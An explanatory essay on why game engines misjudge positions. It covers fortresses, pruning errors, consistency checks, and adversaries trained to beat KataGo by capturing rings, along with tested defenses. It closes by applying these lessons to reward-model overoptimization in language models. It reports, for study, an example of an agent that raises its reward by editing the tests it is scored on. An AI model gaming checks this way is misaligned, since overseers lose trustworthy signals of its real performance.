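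Berliner thought programs of this design were near their limit, since they had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973. He was right that a deeper search only moves the horizon, but moving it far enough helped a great deal. Friedel reports that modern programs find a forced mate in his rook position within a second or two. He tried to recreate the old mistake on his web page, but the engine there still won with a thousandth of a second per move.

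### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which one side is far behind in material but the other side can't make progress. Searching deeper helps little, because there is no later event for the search to find.

An extreme example, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, has these pieces:

| | King | Pawns | Other pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | e2 | a2, b3, c4, c6 | None |
| Black | a6 | a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 | Queen a5, rooks a4 and b5, bishops e5, f4 and g3 |

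In one position, Black is 29 pawns ahead by Shannon's piece values. But Black's king, queen and rooks are shut in behind the pawns, so only the three bishops can move, and all of them are on dark squares. If White keeps the king on light squares and never captures a rook, Black can't give check, and the game ends in a draw by the fifty-move rule.

A search could prove this only by reaching the end of those fifty moves, 100 plies away. Programs score repeated positions as draws, but that doesn't shorten the search much. Black's three bishops can be placed on the free dark squares in 2,600 ways, so Black can shuffle them for fifty moves without repeating a position. If the search stops earlier, a material count still puts Black 29 pawns ahead.

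A network trained by self-play has a different problem, because such positions hardly ever come up in its training games. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested a version of AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and similar puzzles. It solved about 4% of them with a million visits per position. In the original Penrose position, its value network predicted a win for White, but after searching, the program predicted a loss.

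Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without telling it the solutions, and the share it solved rose to 96%. It solved 88% when trained on some of the puzzles and tested on the others, but only 12% when trained on positions based on one Penrose puzzle and tested on those based on another. AlphaZero can therefore learn to evaluate fortresses, but mostly ones similar to those it has trained on.

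In 2012, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko proposed a way to recognise a fortress from a program's evaluations. In an ordinary winning position, deeper searches come closer to the win, so the backed-up value rises, for example from +2.1 to +2.6 and then to +4.0. In a fortress, it stays near +2.1 at every depth. Someone using the program for analysis can watch for this, and a program could use it to avoid exchanges that lead to a fortress.

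A level evaluation does not prove that there is no win, because the evaluation also stays level when a win exists but takes too long to find. Berliner gives an endgame in which White is a pawn ahead and wins by walking the king around the side of the board. The programs of his day searched five plies and scored a king in the centre more highly, so they moved it to the best central square and then back and forth. If each side had one more pawn, on b4 and b5, the position would be a draw. A short search would score White as a pawn ahead in both versions and find no progress in either.

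Stockfish partly remedies this by gradually lowering its evaluation as the fifty-move count rises, which favours lines with pawn moves or captures. This helps it choose a plan over aimless shuffling, but an advantage of 29 pawns still looks winning after a large reduction.

The 4% figure applies to one version of AlphaZero in 2023 and doesn't show how Leela or Stockfish would do today. People also composed these puzzles to confuse computers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often fortresses decide real games.

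### Moves the search skips

Stockfish's documentation describes two ways to limit the search. Pruning skips a move entirely, at least until a later, deeper pass, and a reduction searches an unpromising move less deeply than the others. Together they let Stockfish report a depth of 50 plies while considering about 1.5 moves per ply.

With an effective branching factor of about 1.5, a Stockfish search to depth 50 examines about 1.5^50, or 640 million, positions. Alpha-beta with 30 moves per position and perfect move ordering needs about 750 million leaves to search every line to 11 plies. This full search would be certain to find any forced mate in six moves, while the Stockfish search might miss one despite examining a similar number of positions.

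Reductions can make a program find a mate later, even when it doesn't drop any of the moves. Suppose a mate in five, which takes nine plies, begins with two quiet moves by the attacker, and the program at first searches each of them three plies less deeply than usual. The mate then won't appear until the program reports a depth of 15.

Null-move pruning, a common shortcut, has a well-known weakness. The program lets the side to move pass, then runs a shallower search. If that side is still doing well enough, the program assumes that a real move would do at least as well and stops examining the position. As the University of Vermont's *The horizon problem* points out, this assumes that moving generally improves a player's position.

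Null-move pruning assumes that making a move is at least as good as passing. This is false in zugzwang, where a player would rather pass. Suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on d4, and Black has a king on d7. If Black has to move, the black king must step aside, White's king advances and White wins. If Black could pass, White's king would have to step aside and the game would be a draw. A program using null-move pruning could therefore score the position as safe for Black and reject the white move that led to it. Programs usually turn null-move pruning off when the side to move has only a king and pawns, since zugzwang is most common there, but it can also occur with other pieces on the board.

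A pruning error usually shows up as a sudden jump in the evaluation at great depth, when the program returns to a move it had dropped. Searching longer or considering more moves often corrects the error. But the test with Stockfish's two best moves showed that a wider search weakens play overall at a fixed time limit. Stockfish's developers accept some missed mates because the deeper search wins more games, and a program that misses a mate in six is often winning anyway.

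### Ladders and AlphaGo's fourth game

Go has a simple sequence, called a ladder, that runs much longer than most tactics in chess. Black threatens to capture a white stone, White extends it with a second stone, and Black threatens both. This repeats in a zigzag diagonally across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, White loses all the stones in it. If another white stone stands in its path, White connects to that stone and escapes, and Black's scattered stones are usually in serious trouble.

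A ladder from one corner to the opposite one can take more than 50 plies. Each move is forced, so a special routine can follow the sequence with little computation. A general search may spread its visits over other moves long before it reaches the edge, and a network has to learn to relate stones that are far apart. Beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. The 2016 version of AlphaGo did not need to learn them because its network received the results of a ladder calculation as input, and KataGo's network also receives such information.

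AlphaGo's most famous mistake was harder to repair with an extra input. AlphaGo won the first three games of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In the fourth, it had built a large area in the centre when Lee, playing White, placed a stone between two black stones there on move 78. AlphaGo answered badly and lost.

According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's policy network had given Lee's move a probability of about one in 10,000. The search's selection rule gives an unvisited move a bonus of c · p · √N, where c is a constant, p is the move's probability, and N is the number of visits to the position where the move is available, not to the whole tree. If c is 1 and a move needs a bonus of 0.1 to compete with the others, a move with p = 0.1 needs one visit to the position, while a move with p = 0.0001 needs a million.

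The low probability can explain why AlphaGo allowed the move, but not why it kept overestimating its chances afterward. Once the stone was on the board, the search no longer had to find the move. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. The value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. So the evaluation must have been wrong about many of the positions that followed, and the search had been averaging those errors.

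David Silver, who led the project, later called such lasting misjudgments delusions. DeepMind's main remedy was more and better self-play. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee, so it was much stronger, but it could still have had such errors. Researchers later found that strong Go programs misjudge groups of stones that form a ring.

### Contradictory evaluations

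Abramson and Korf's consistency test can expose a wrong evaluation without any true values. The same idea works for any two positions that must have equal value, since a program that evaluates them differently contradicts itself. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in Leela with four tests:

- Swap the colours of all the pieces, turn the board around and let the other side move.
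- Rotate or reflect a position that has no pawns and no castling rights.
- Play a move when it is the only legal one.
- Play the move that Leela itself recommends.

The last two tests are close to Abramson and Korf's. The fourth is slightly less strict than the others because small changes are normal as a game nears its end.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With 400 visits per position, they differed by more than the stated amounts in these shares of the positions:

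| Test | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the rest. It comes from 200,000 random arrangements of eight pieces, and each figure is the largest difference among several versions of the same board. The other rows each come from 400,000 middlegame positions from master games.

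Large contradictions are rare, but some would lose games. In one master game, Leela recommended moving a black rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate was 0%, because White could force mate.

More search reduces the contradictions without eliminating them. For recommended moves, the figures were:

| Visits | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 11.2% |
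| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Eight times as many visits removed about four fifths of the differences over 0.1. If that rate continued, removing nine tenths of them would take about 18 times as many visits.

Random sampling also understates how bad the worst cases are. Fluri and colleagues searched for such cases with a genetic algorithm. It started from random boards, kept those where Leela's evaluations were most inconsistent, and combined and altered them to produce new ones. With 1,600 visits, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5% of the boards the algorithm examined, compared with 0.05% of random boards.

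Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in Stockfish 15.1. When they swapped the colours, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions, far more often than Leela's. But much of that comes from Stockfish's steep scale. On the curve from September 2026, a rise from +0.50 to +1.00 changes the expected result by more than 0.4 on Leela's scale.

How consistently Stockfish evaluates positions depends heavily on how many it searches. Fluri and colleagues tested it with a neural network and with a hand-written evaluation, letting each version search enough positions to match Leela's playing strength, about 81,000 for the network and 4.1 million for the hand-written evaluation. The hand-written version gave inconsistent evaluations less often. When they cut its search to 81,000 positions as well, it was about as inconsistent as the network or more so, and the share of rotated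 boards whose evaluations differed from the originals by more than 0.25 rose from 1.2% to 12.4%.

Earlier researchers had reported many contradictions in Stockfish 15, using searches of only 10 plies and a collection that included random positions and chess problems. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues got the same results under the same conditions in their 2025 study, *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. When they used positions from real games and a depth of 20, most of the contradictions disappeared. Both changes were needed, because deeper search on the original collection made contradictions between colour-swapped positions more common.

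The difference between Stockfish's evaluations of a position and of the same position with the colours swapped can vary erratically with search depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, the evaluation at depth 20 was +0.66. With the colours swapped, it should have been about −0.66, but it was −2.17. The two evaluations agreed within a reasonable margin at depths 19 and 21, and at every depth from 25 on. Martin and colleagues ran much longer searches on 200 realistic positions, and in every case the contradictions stopped at some depth.

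Martin and colleagues found that the main cause of the differences between Stockfish's results for a position and its reflection is the order in which the program lists legal moves. This order depends on the squares, so reflecting the board changes it. It affects which moves Stockfish examines first and which it prunes, and this can change the result of an unfinished search. When the researchers forced the same order in both versions of a position, most of the differences vanished. They concluded that the contradictions are a normal feature of the search, not a bug.

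That is a fair defence of the code, but a user who stops at depth 20 still gets a wrong evaluation of at least one of the two positions. In practice, the user can search deeper, or analyse both positions and distrust the result if the evaluations disagree. The newest engine in the study was Stockfish 16, released in 2023, and several versions have come out since.

Passing the colour test is weak evidence that an evaluation is right. A program that counts only material passes it in the Penrose position, yet scores the side with the bishops as 29 pawns ahead when the position is a draw.

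### A team of different players

When an error comes from what one network has learned, another player that plays differently may not make the same mistake. Zahavy and colleagues tested this by training ten AlphaZero players. All ten share one network, and an extra input specifies which player it is acting as. One player trains only to win. The other nine are also rewarded for having their pieces on different squares from the player most similar to them. This reward falls to zero once two players are different enough, so they don't have to play badly to be different. Together, the ten played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

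The players learned to choose different opening moves, castle at different times and arrange their pawns differently. As a team, they solved more puzzles than AlphaZero on five collections of hard positions, including the Penrose set.

The more generous way to count what a team solves is to give credit if any of its ten players finds the answer, but this requires someone who already knows the answer. In a game, the team needs a rule for choosing among its players' moves. Taking the player with the highest evaluation would favour whichever player overestimates most, the same selection bias that affects minimax. Zahavy and colleagues therefore consider all players whose evaluations are close to the highest and pick the one with the lowest evaluation.

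In matches, the team was 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and its best single player was 30 points stronger. Most of the gain therefore came from the training. Choosing a player for each position added about 20 points, because different players were good at different openings.

Some of the improvement on puzzles probably comes from having several attempts. Ordinary AlphaZero networks trained from different random starting weights also solved more puzzles together than one did alone, although more varied teams did better than more uniform ones. The team runs a separate search for each of its ten players, so choosing a move takes about ten times as much computing as one search of the same length. Because all ten players learn from the same kind of self-play, they can still share a mistake about positions that none of them has encountered.

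## Opponents trained to exploit the evaluation

Ordinary test games rarely reveal an evaluation function's errors in positions that almost never come up, but an opponent that deliberately seeks out such positions can reach one in nearly every game.

Exploitability is the theoretical measure of this weakness. It is how much more the best possible opponent would score against the program than against perfect play. Nobody can compute it for Go, but any opponent that regularly beats the program gives a lower bound. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They released a first attack in 2022 and later added a much stronger one.

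### Training against a fixed opponent

KataGo learns by playing itself. Wang and colleagues' program, the adversary, learned by playing one fixed version of KataGo, and it trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn to move. It started from random weights and otherwise followed the AlphaZero method closely.

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, as anyone with a copy of the program can. It had no access to the network's weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass.

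An ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses the program's own networks to choose moves for both sides, but the adversary's search took the opponent's moves from KataGo's policy network. Suppose a trap wins if KataGo plays the wrong reply and loses otherwise. Minimax would score the trap as a loss. But if KataGo's policy network assigns the wrong reply a probability of 95%, the adversary's search gives the trap a 95% chance of winning.

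This prediction of KataGo's moves is accurate only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating KataGo's search at each of its turns, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

The adversary first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, because a program with random weights would lose every game to a strong version and learn little. It moved to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. After it reached the strongest, Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's search step by step, from one visit per move to 131,072.

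Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of an early estimate for KataGo's own training and 10% of a later, higher one. The adversary played only about 1 million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but games against a KataGo that searches deeply take a lot of computation.

The adversary beat KataGo despite being much weaker at Go overall, so its wins point to a particular weakness in KataGo. In over 2,300 games on the Go server KGS, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, himself a novice, beat the adversary convincingly.

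### The passing attack

Training the first adversary took 20 days of computing, 0.13% of KataGo's total. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to end the game too early.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured these stones but passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The match used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computer Go, under which most stones still on the board count as alive. KataGo therefore got no points for the areas around the scattered stones, and lost.

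Two people finishing such a game would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. Some observers therefore suggested that KataGo had passed because it was following human custom, which would make the test unfair. Wang and colleagues answered that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and it had trained on the rules used in the test at least as often as on any others.

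The attack did exploit an evaluation error. In each of 250 sampled games, KataGo's network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three. Still, the attack is weak evidence of a problem with KataGo's understanding of Go, because it won only 15% of games when KataGo had 8 visits per move and stopped working at about 32.

Wang and colleagues also found a simple repair. They prohibited KataGo from passing while any move outside its completely safe territory remained, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The repair created a small weakness, because passing is the best move in some positions. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, which exposed a problem unrelated to scoring.

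### Capturing a ring

In Go, adjacent stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling all of them. The second adversary wins by capturing a large group that forms a ring:

1. It places a few stones in one part of the board and lets KataGo surround them.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
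3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo mostly plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it.

A strong player on the team analysed a typical game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began its small group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the game.

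Giving KataGo more search made the attack less successful, but not by much:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any person at 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary's win rate at that setting comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

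Under the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above a program far stronger than the best human players. That rating would be absurd for a player that loses to beginners. No single scale can describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary.

The same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs stronger than any person. These rates are low, but a novice should win none of these games, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, not its actual opponents'.

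People can use the method more flexibly than the adversary does. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a plain-language account of the work, identifies the team's Go expert as Kellin Pelrine, an amateur. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS. He beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

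### Why the network misjudges rings

In most of the games KataGo loses this way, its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The error depends on the ring being closed. When Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone so that a ring no longer joined up, the evaluation changed dramatically, even though the score, the safety of every group and the best move stayed practically the same.

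David Wu, who created KataGo, explained this in a discussion of the 2023 forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The network can count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

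In a row of four stones with 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties, none of them shared, the second stone receives 1 from the left and 3 from the right, adds its own 0, and gets the correct total of 4. In a large ring with four liberties in all, the sums travel around in both directions and carry no record of where they started. After one full lap, each stone has received 4 from each side, so its total is at least 8, and after two laps it is at least 16. This overcount makes the group look safe even when the opponent is about to capture it.

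A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Self-play does little to teach it, because large rings whose safety is in doubt are rare. Wu estimates that they occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings are common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. He had tested three other programs on ring positions by hand, and all of them made the same error. KataGo's predictions for such positions also changed quickly once he added some to its training, which fits his account.

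Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside the network. They compared its activations, the numbers that each layer computes, for nearly identical positions with a closed and a broken ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a grid of numbers covering the board) differed across the whole board. Mostly the same channels differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions. When the ring was already broken and the researchers changed something else, these channels no longer stood out.

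So these channels respond to closed rings, but the error may not start there, because the original and retrained networks began to diverge some layers earlier. The comparisons also don't show that the network counts liberties twice.

The problem is probably not limited to rings either. Partway through training, the adversary won when KataGo played without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which weren't rings. That attack almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which may be why the adversary later switched to attacking rings.

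### Why the search finds the capture too late

A search could correct the evaluation by reaching the capture. However, the value network rates nearly every earlier position as a win for KataGo, so the search's average value changes little until enough visits have followed the whole sequence. As in Berliner's examples, the loss lies beyond the search horizon, but this opponent has trained to put it there.

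Wang and colleagues took ten lost games and gave KataGo more visits at its last chance to save each one:

| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

The games in which search looked like a good remedy came from an early version of the adversary, which had never trained against more than 256 visits. After training against deeper searches, the adversary set traps that took longer to close. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. In five positions from games against KataGo with 1 million visits, even a search of a billion visits chose a losing move.

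The adversary also lost some games through its own mistakes. It won 41 of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits. In 5 of the other 9, it reached a winning position but let the ring escape. It found the right move in all five once its search simulated enough of KataGo's search. With that improvement, it might have won as many as 46 games.

### Three defenses

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he selected by hand. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo with only 32 visits per move. But after 1,155 more days of computing, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

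Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this or two other defenses would hold up against an opponent that keeps adapting. For each one they trained new adversaries against the defended program. Against KataGo's own defense, further training raised the original adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, at 8% of the computing that had gone into the defended network. The 92% presumably comes from games with fairly little search, because the rates at 4,096 visits are lower:

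| Program attacked | Adversary's computing as a share of the program's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (no defense) | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 26% | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

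Sixteen times as much search cut the December 2023 network's losses from 65% to 27%. But Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is already stronger than any person at 64 visits, and with a thousand times that many it still lost more than a quarter of its games to an opponent that plays Go very badly. The same sixteenfold increase helped the May 2024 network much less, though that doesn't mean the newer network is more vulnerable, because it was attacked with a different adversary.

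They also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't involve rings. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could take one back, but the recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. A seemingly dead group of the adversary's stones then survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though the network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but worked less well against longer searches.

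For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues repeated the contest on a larger scale. They trained KataGo on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. They did this nine times. The final KataGo usually beat the eight adversaries it had trained against, but the ninth adversary beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the program's computing. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the training provided some protection. The training may also have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final version lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it started from, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

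These rounds also show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. Three of the intermediate versions held up well against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the ninth adversary later beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

The third defense tested Wu's explanation. If the weakness comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a transformer might not have it, because it can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a transformer, and they estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays about as well as the strongest professionals. It won two of three games against professionals. However, *Adversarial policies in Go* adds that Ryan Li, who played two of those games, had agreed before his second to avoid an opening pattern that had caused the program trouble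 in his first.

The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, without new training. After further training, which took nearly three quarters as much computing as the transformer's own, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Its wins rule out convolution as a necessary cause. The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare to make a correct method worth learning, could apply to any network that learns from self-play. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to defend against such an attack.

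They think that training against enough different attacks might still work, but it would take a lot of computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how vulnerable KataGo's networks are in 2026.

### Strong on average

Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Ratings and self-play measure average strength, and Tseng and colleagues propose a test for the worst cases. In their test, an observer who knows everything chooses some moments in a game at which a competent person takes over from the program. The program fails if that person would consistently win a game that the program goes on to lose. KataGo fails in the ring games because an amateur who took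 over would save the ring.

One commenter on the forum post objected that the comparison is unfair to KataGo, because anyone who could play millions of games against a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would probably find a way to beat him too. This is a reasonable point about the training, which relied on an opponent that never changes. The real Carlsen would stop falling for a trick after losing to it a few times. But the objection doesn't explain why novices avoid the ring trap without ever having seen it, while a program that beats every professional repeatedly loses to it.

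Wang and colleagues left other games to later work and noted that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so their results don't establish whether strong chess engines have a comparable weakness. The contradictory evaluations that Fluri and colleagues found in Leela don't establish this either, because an attacker also has to reach such a position from the start of a game, against an opponent that is trying to win. In Go, Wang and colleagues could easily build a board by hand on which KataGo, playing itself from the winning side, lost 40% of the time. The ring attack is much stronger evidence of a weakness than a hand-built board, because the adversary starts from an empty board and KataGo chooses all its own moves.

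## What the game case shows about goals that cannot be checked

In the ring games, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring. One could describe KataGo as trying to win and misjudging its position, or as trying to reach positions that its network rates highly and succeeding. The difference matters for any goal that nobody can check directly. Better information can correct a wrong estimate of winning, but a program whose goal is a high rating has made no mistake to correct.

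### An estimate of winning, or a goal in its place

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on AI alignment, distinguishes what people really want (V), the formal target they give a system (T), and the system's current estimate of that target (U). For a chess program, V is winning, T is the result under the programmed rules, and U is the evaluation. In games, T and V are practically the same. The passing attack was a rare exception because it depended on scoring rules that differ from human custom.

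Chess programs treat the evaluation as an estimate and override it when they can determine the actual result. Suppose one move leads to a position evaluated at +12, and the search has found that another forces mate in six. A minimax program plays the mate, because programmers rank a proven mate above every evaluation. Stockfish also ranks a tablebase win above its evaluations. Plain Monte Carlo tree search gives a mate less weight, because it averages that result with many estimates.

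Everywhere else, the program chooses moves by its evaluation alone. Given a fortress it evaluates at +29 and a won position it evaluates at +3, it will pick the fortress and draw. It will do the same in the next game, because its network doesn't change until someone retrains it. In Samuel's checkers program, even training couldn't have lowered the weight of piece advantage, because Samuel excluded it from the learning.

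During training, the evaluation behaves like an estimate of winning, because game results keep correcting it. During a game, only a proof of the game's outcome can override it. When the search finds no such proof, the program plays exactly as it would if a high evaluation were its goal.

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* denies that a chess program is trying to win. Once training is over, the program receives no reward for winning. It doesn't seek out more games or react when an opponent makes an illegal move. "Trying to win" predicts its choices among legal moves well, but the program does none of the many things outside the board that would also help it win. The post attributes this to how the program was trained, not to a lack of intelligence. Many different goals would produce the same chess moves, so training on chess moves can't favour the few that also amount to "trying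 to win" in the wider world.

The post also claims that chess programs don't bait weaker opponents into mistakes, which is too strong because Leela does something close to it in odds games. But Leela does it with chess moves, so the main argument still holds.

An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that chess programs do pursue a goal but are safe because they have so few possible outputs that a person could check them all in advance. The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs, and that a language model trained to play chess might become good at it without acquiring any wish to win.

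Much of this dispute arises because the two use the word "goal" differently. They agree that success at chess doesn't make a program pursue winning by other means. Chess therefore shows how well a system can pursue a target through a fixed set of moves, but it is very weak evidence about what a more general system would aim at.

### Five premises

Chess and Go programs became far stronger than people although they can't check whether they are winning in most positions. It is tempting to conclude that better search and better evaluation would also bring an agent closer to other goals that it can't check. That inference relies on at least five premises:

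1. Finished attempts have a true result.
2. The agent can simulate the consequences of its actions exactly.
3. Its search sometimes reaches the end.
4. The situations it trains on resemble those it will meet.
5. It can act only through permitted moves.

In games, the rules determine the result, so nobody has to judge it. For a goal such as giving good advice, somebody still has to judge the finished attempt. Suppose the judges prefer the worse of two answers 60% of the time on some kind of question, perhaps because it sounds more confident. Training a system on a million of their comparisons would only reinforce the wrong ranking, because more data reduces the random error in the judgments but not the bias.

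The rules also let a program simulate moves exactly. Every position in a chess search is one that the moves would really produce, even if the program evaluates it wrongly. If an agent instead has to predict consequences, and gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, it will predict all of a 20-step line correctly 82% of the time and all of a 50-step line 61% of the time. Searching further ahead then adds errors as well as information, which may have happened to MuZero in Ms. Pac-Man. Exact simulation isn't always necessary, though, since MuZero's predictions in Go were good enough for longer searches to help.

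Few lines in a chess search end in mate, but training uses those few to correct the evaluations of earlier positions. If an agent's projects never finish during its search or training, it can only compare its evaluations with later ones. Even a useless function can pass that test, because its evaluations only have to agree with each other.

Training positions resemble those the program meets in use mostly because of self-play. If a network overrates some kind of position, the program steers toward it, loses from it, and learns to rate it lower. Self-play is therefore most likely to expose the errors that attract the program. This works only if the opponent exploits the error, and in self-play the opponent is a copy that misjudges the same positions. That is why self-play did not correct the errors with rings and fortresses. An agent trained in one setting and used in another gets even less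 correction.

The last premise is easy to overlook because a chess program can only return legal moves, and no legal move changes how the game is scored. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains a company's software and might be rewarded for the number of tests the code passes. If the agent can also edit the tests, it can raise that number without improving the code.

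### When the judge is a model

Unlike game programs, which can be checked against wins and losses, language models often have no true result to train on. Instead, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well with the reward model. If the reward model is wrong about an answer, nothing in this last step corrects it.

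To measure the effect, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a true reward they could compute. They used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and let it label 100,000 comparisons. On these they trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote n answers to each prompt and the proxy picked the one it liked best. The gold score of the chosen answers at first rose with n, then fell:

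R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
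| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning against the proxy, the true reward also rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that skip the separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward.

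More recent work asks how much additional comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let them choose among up to 8,192 answers. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

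√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimization may move the answers (it corresponds to d² above). Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimization can't raise this ceiling. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

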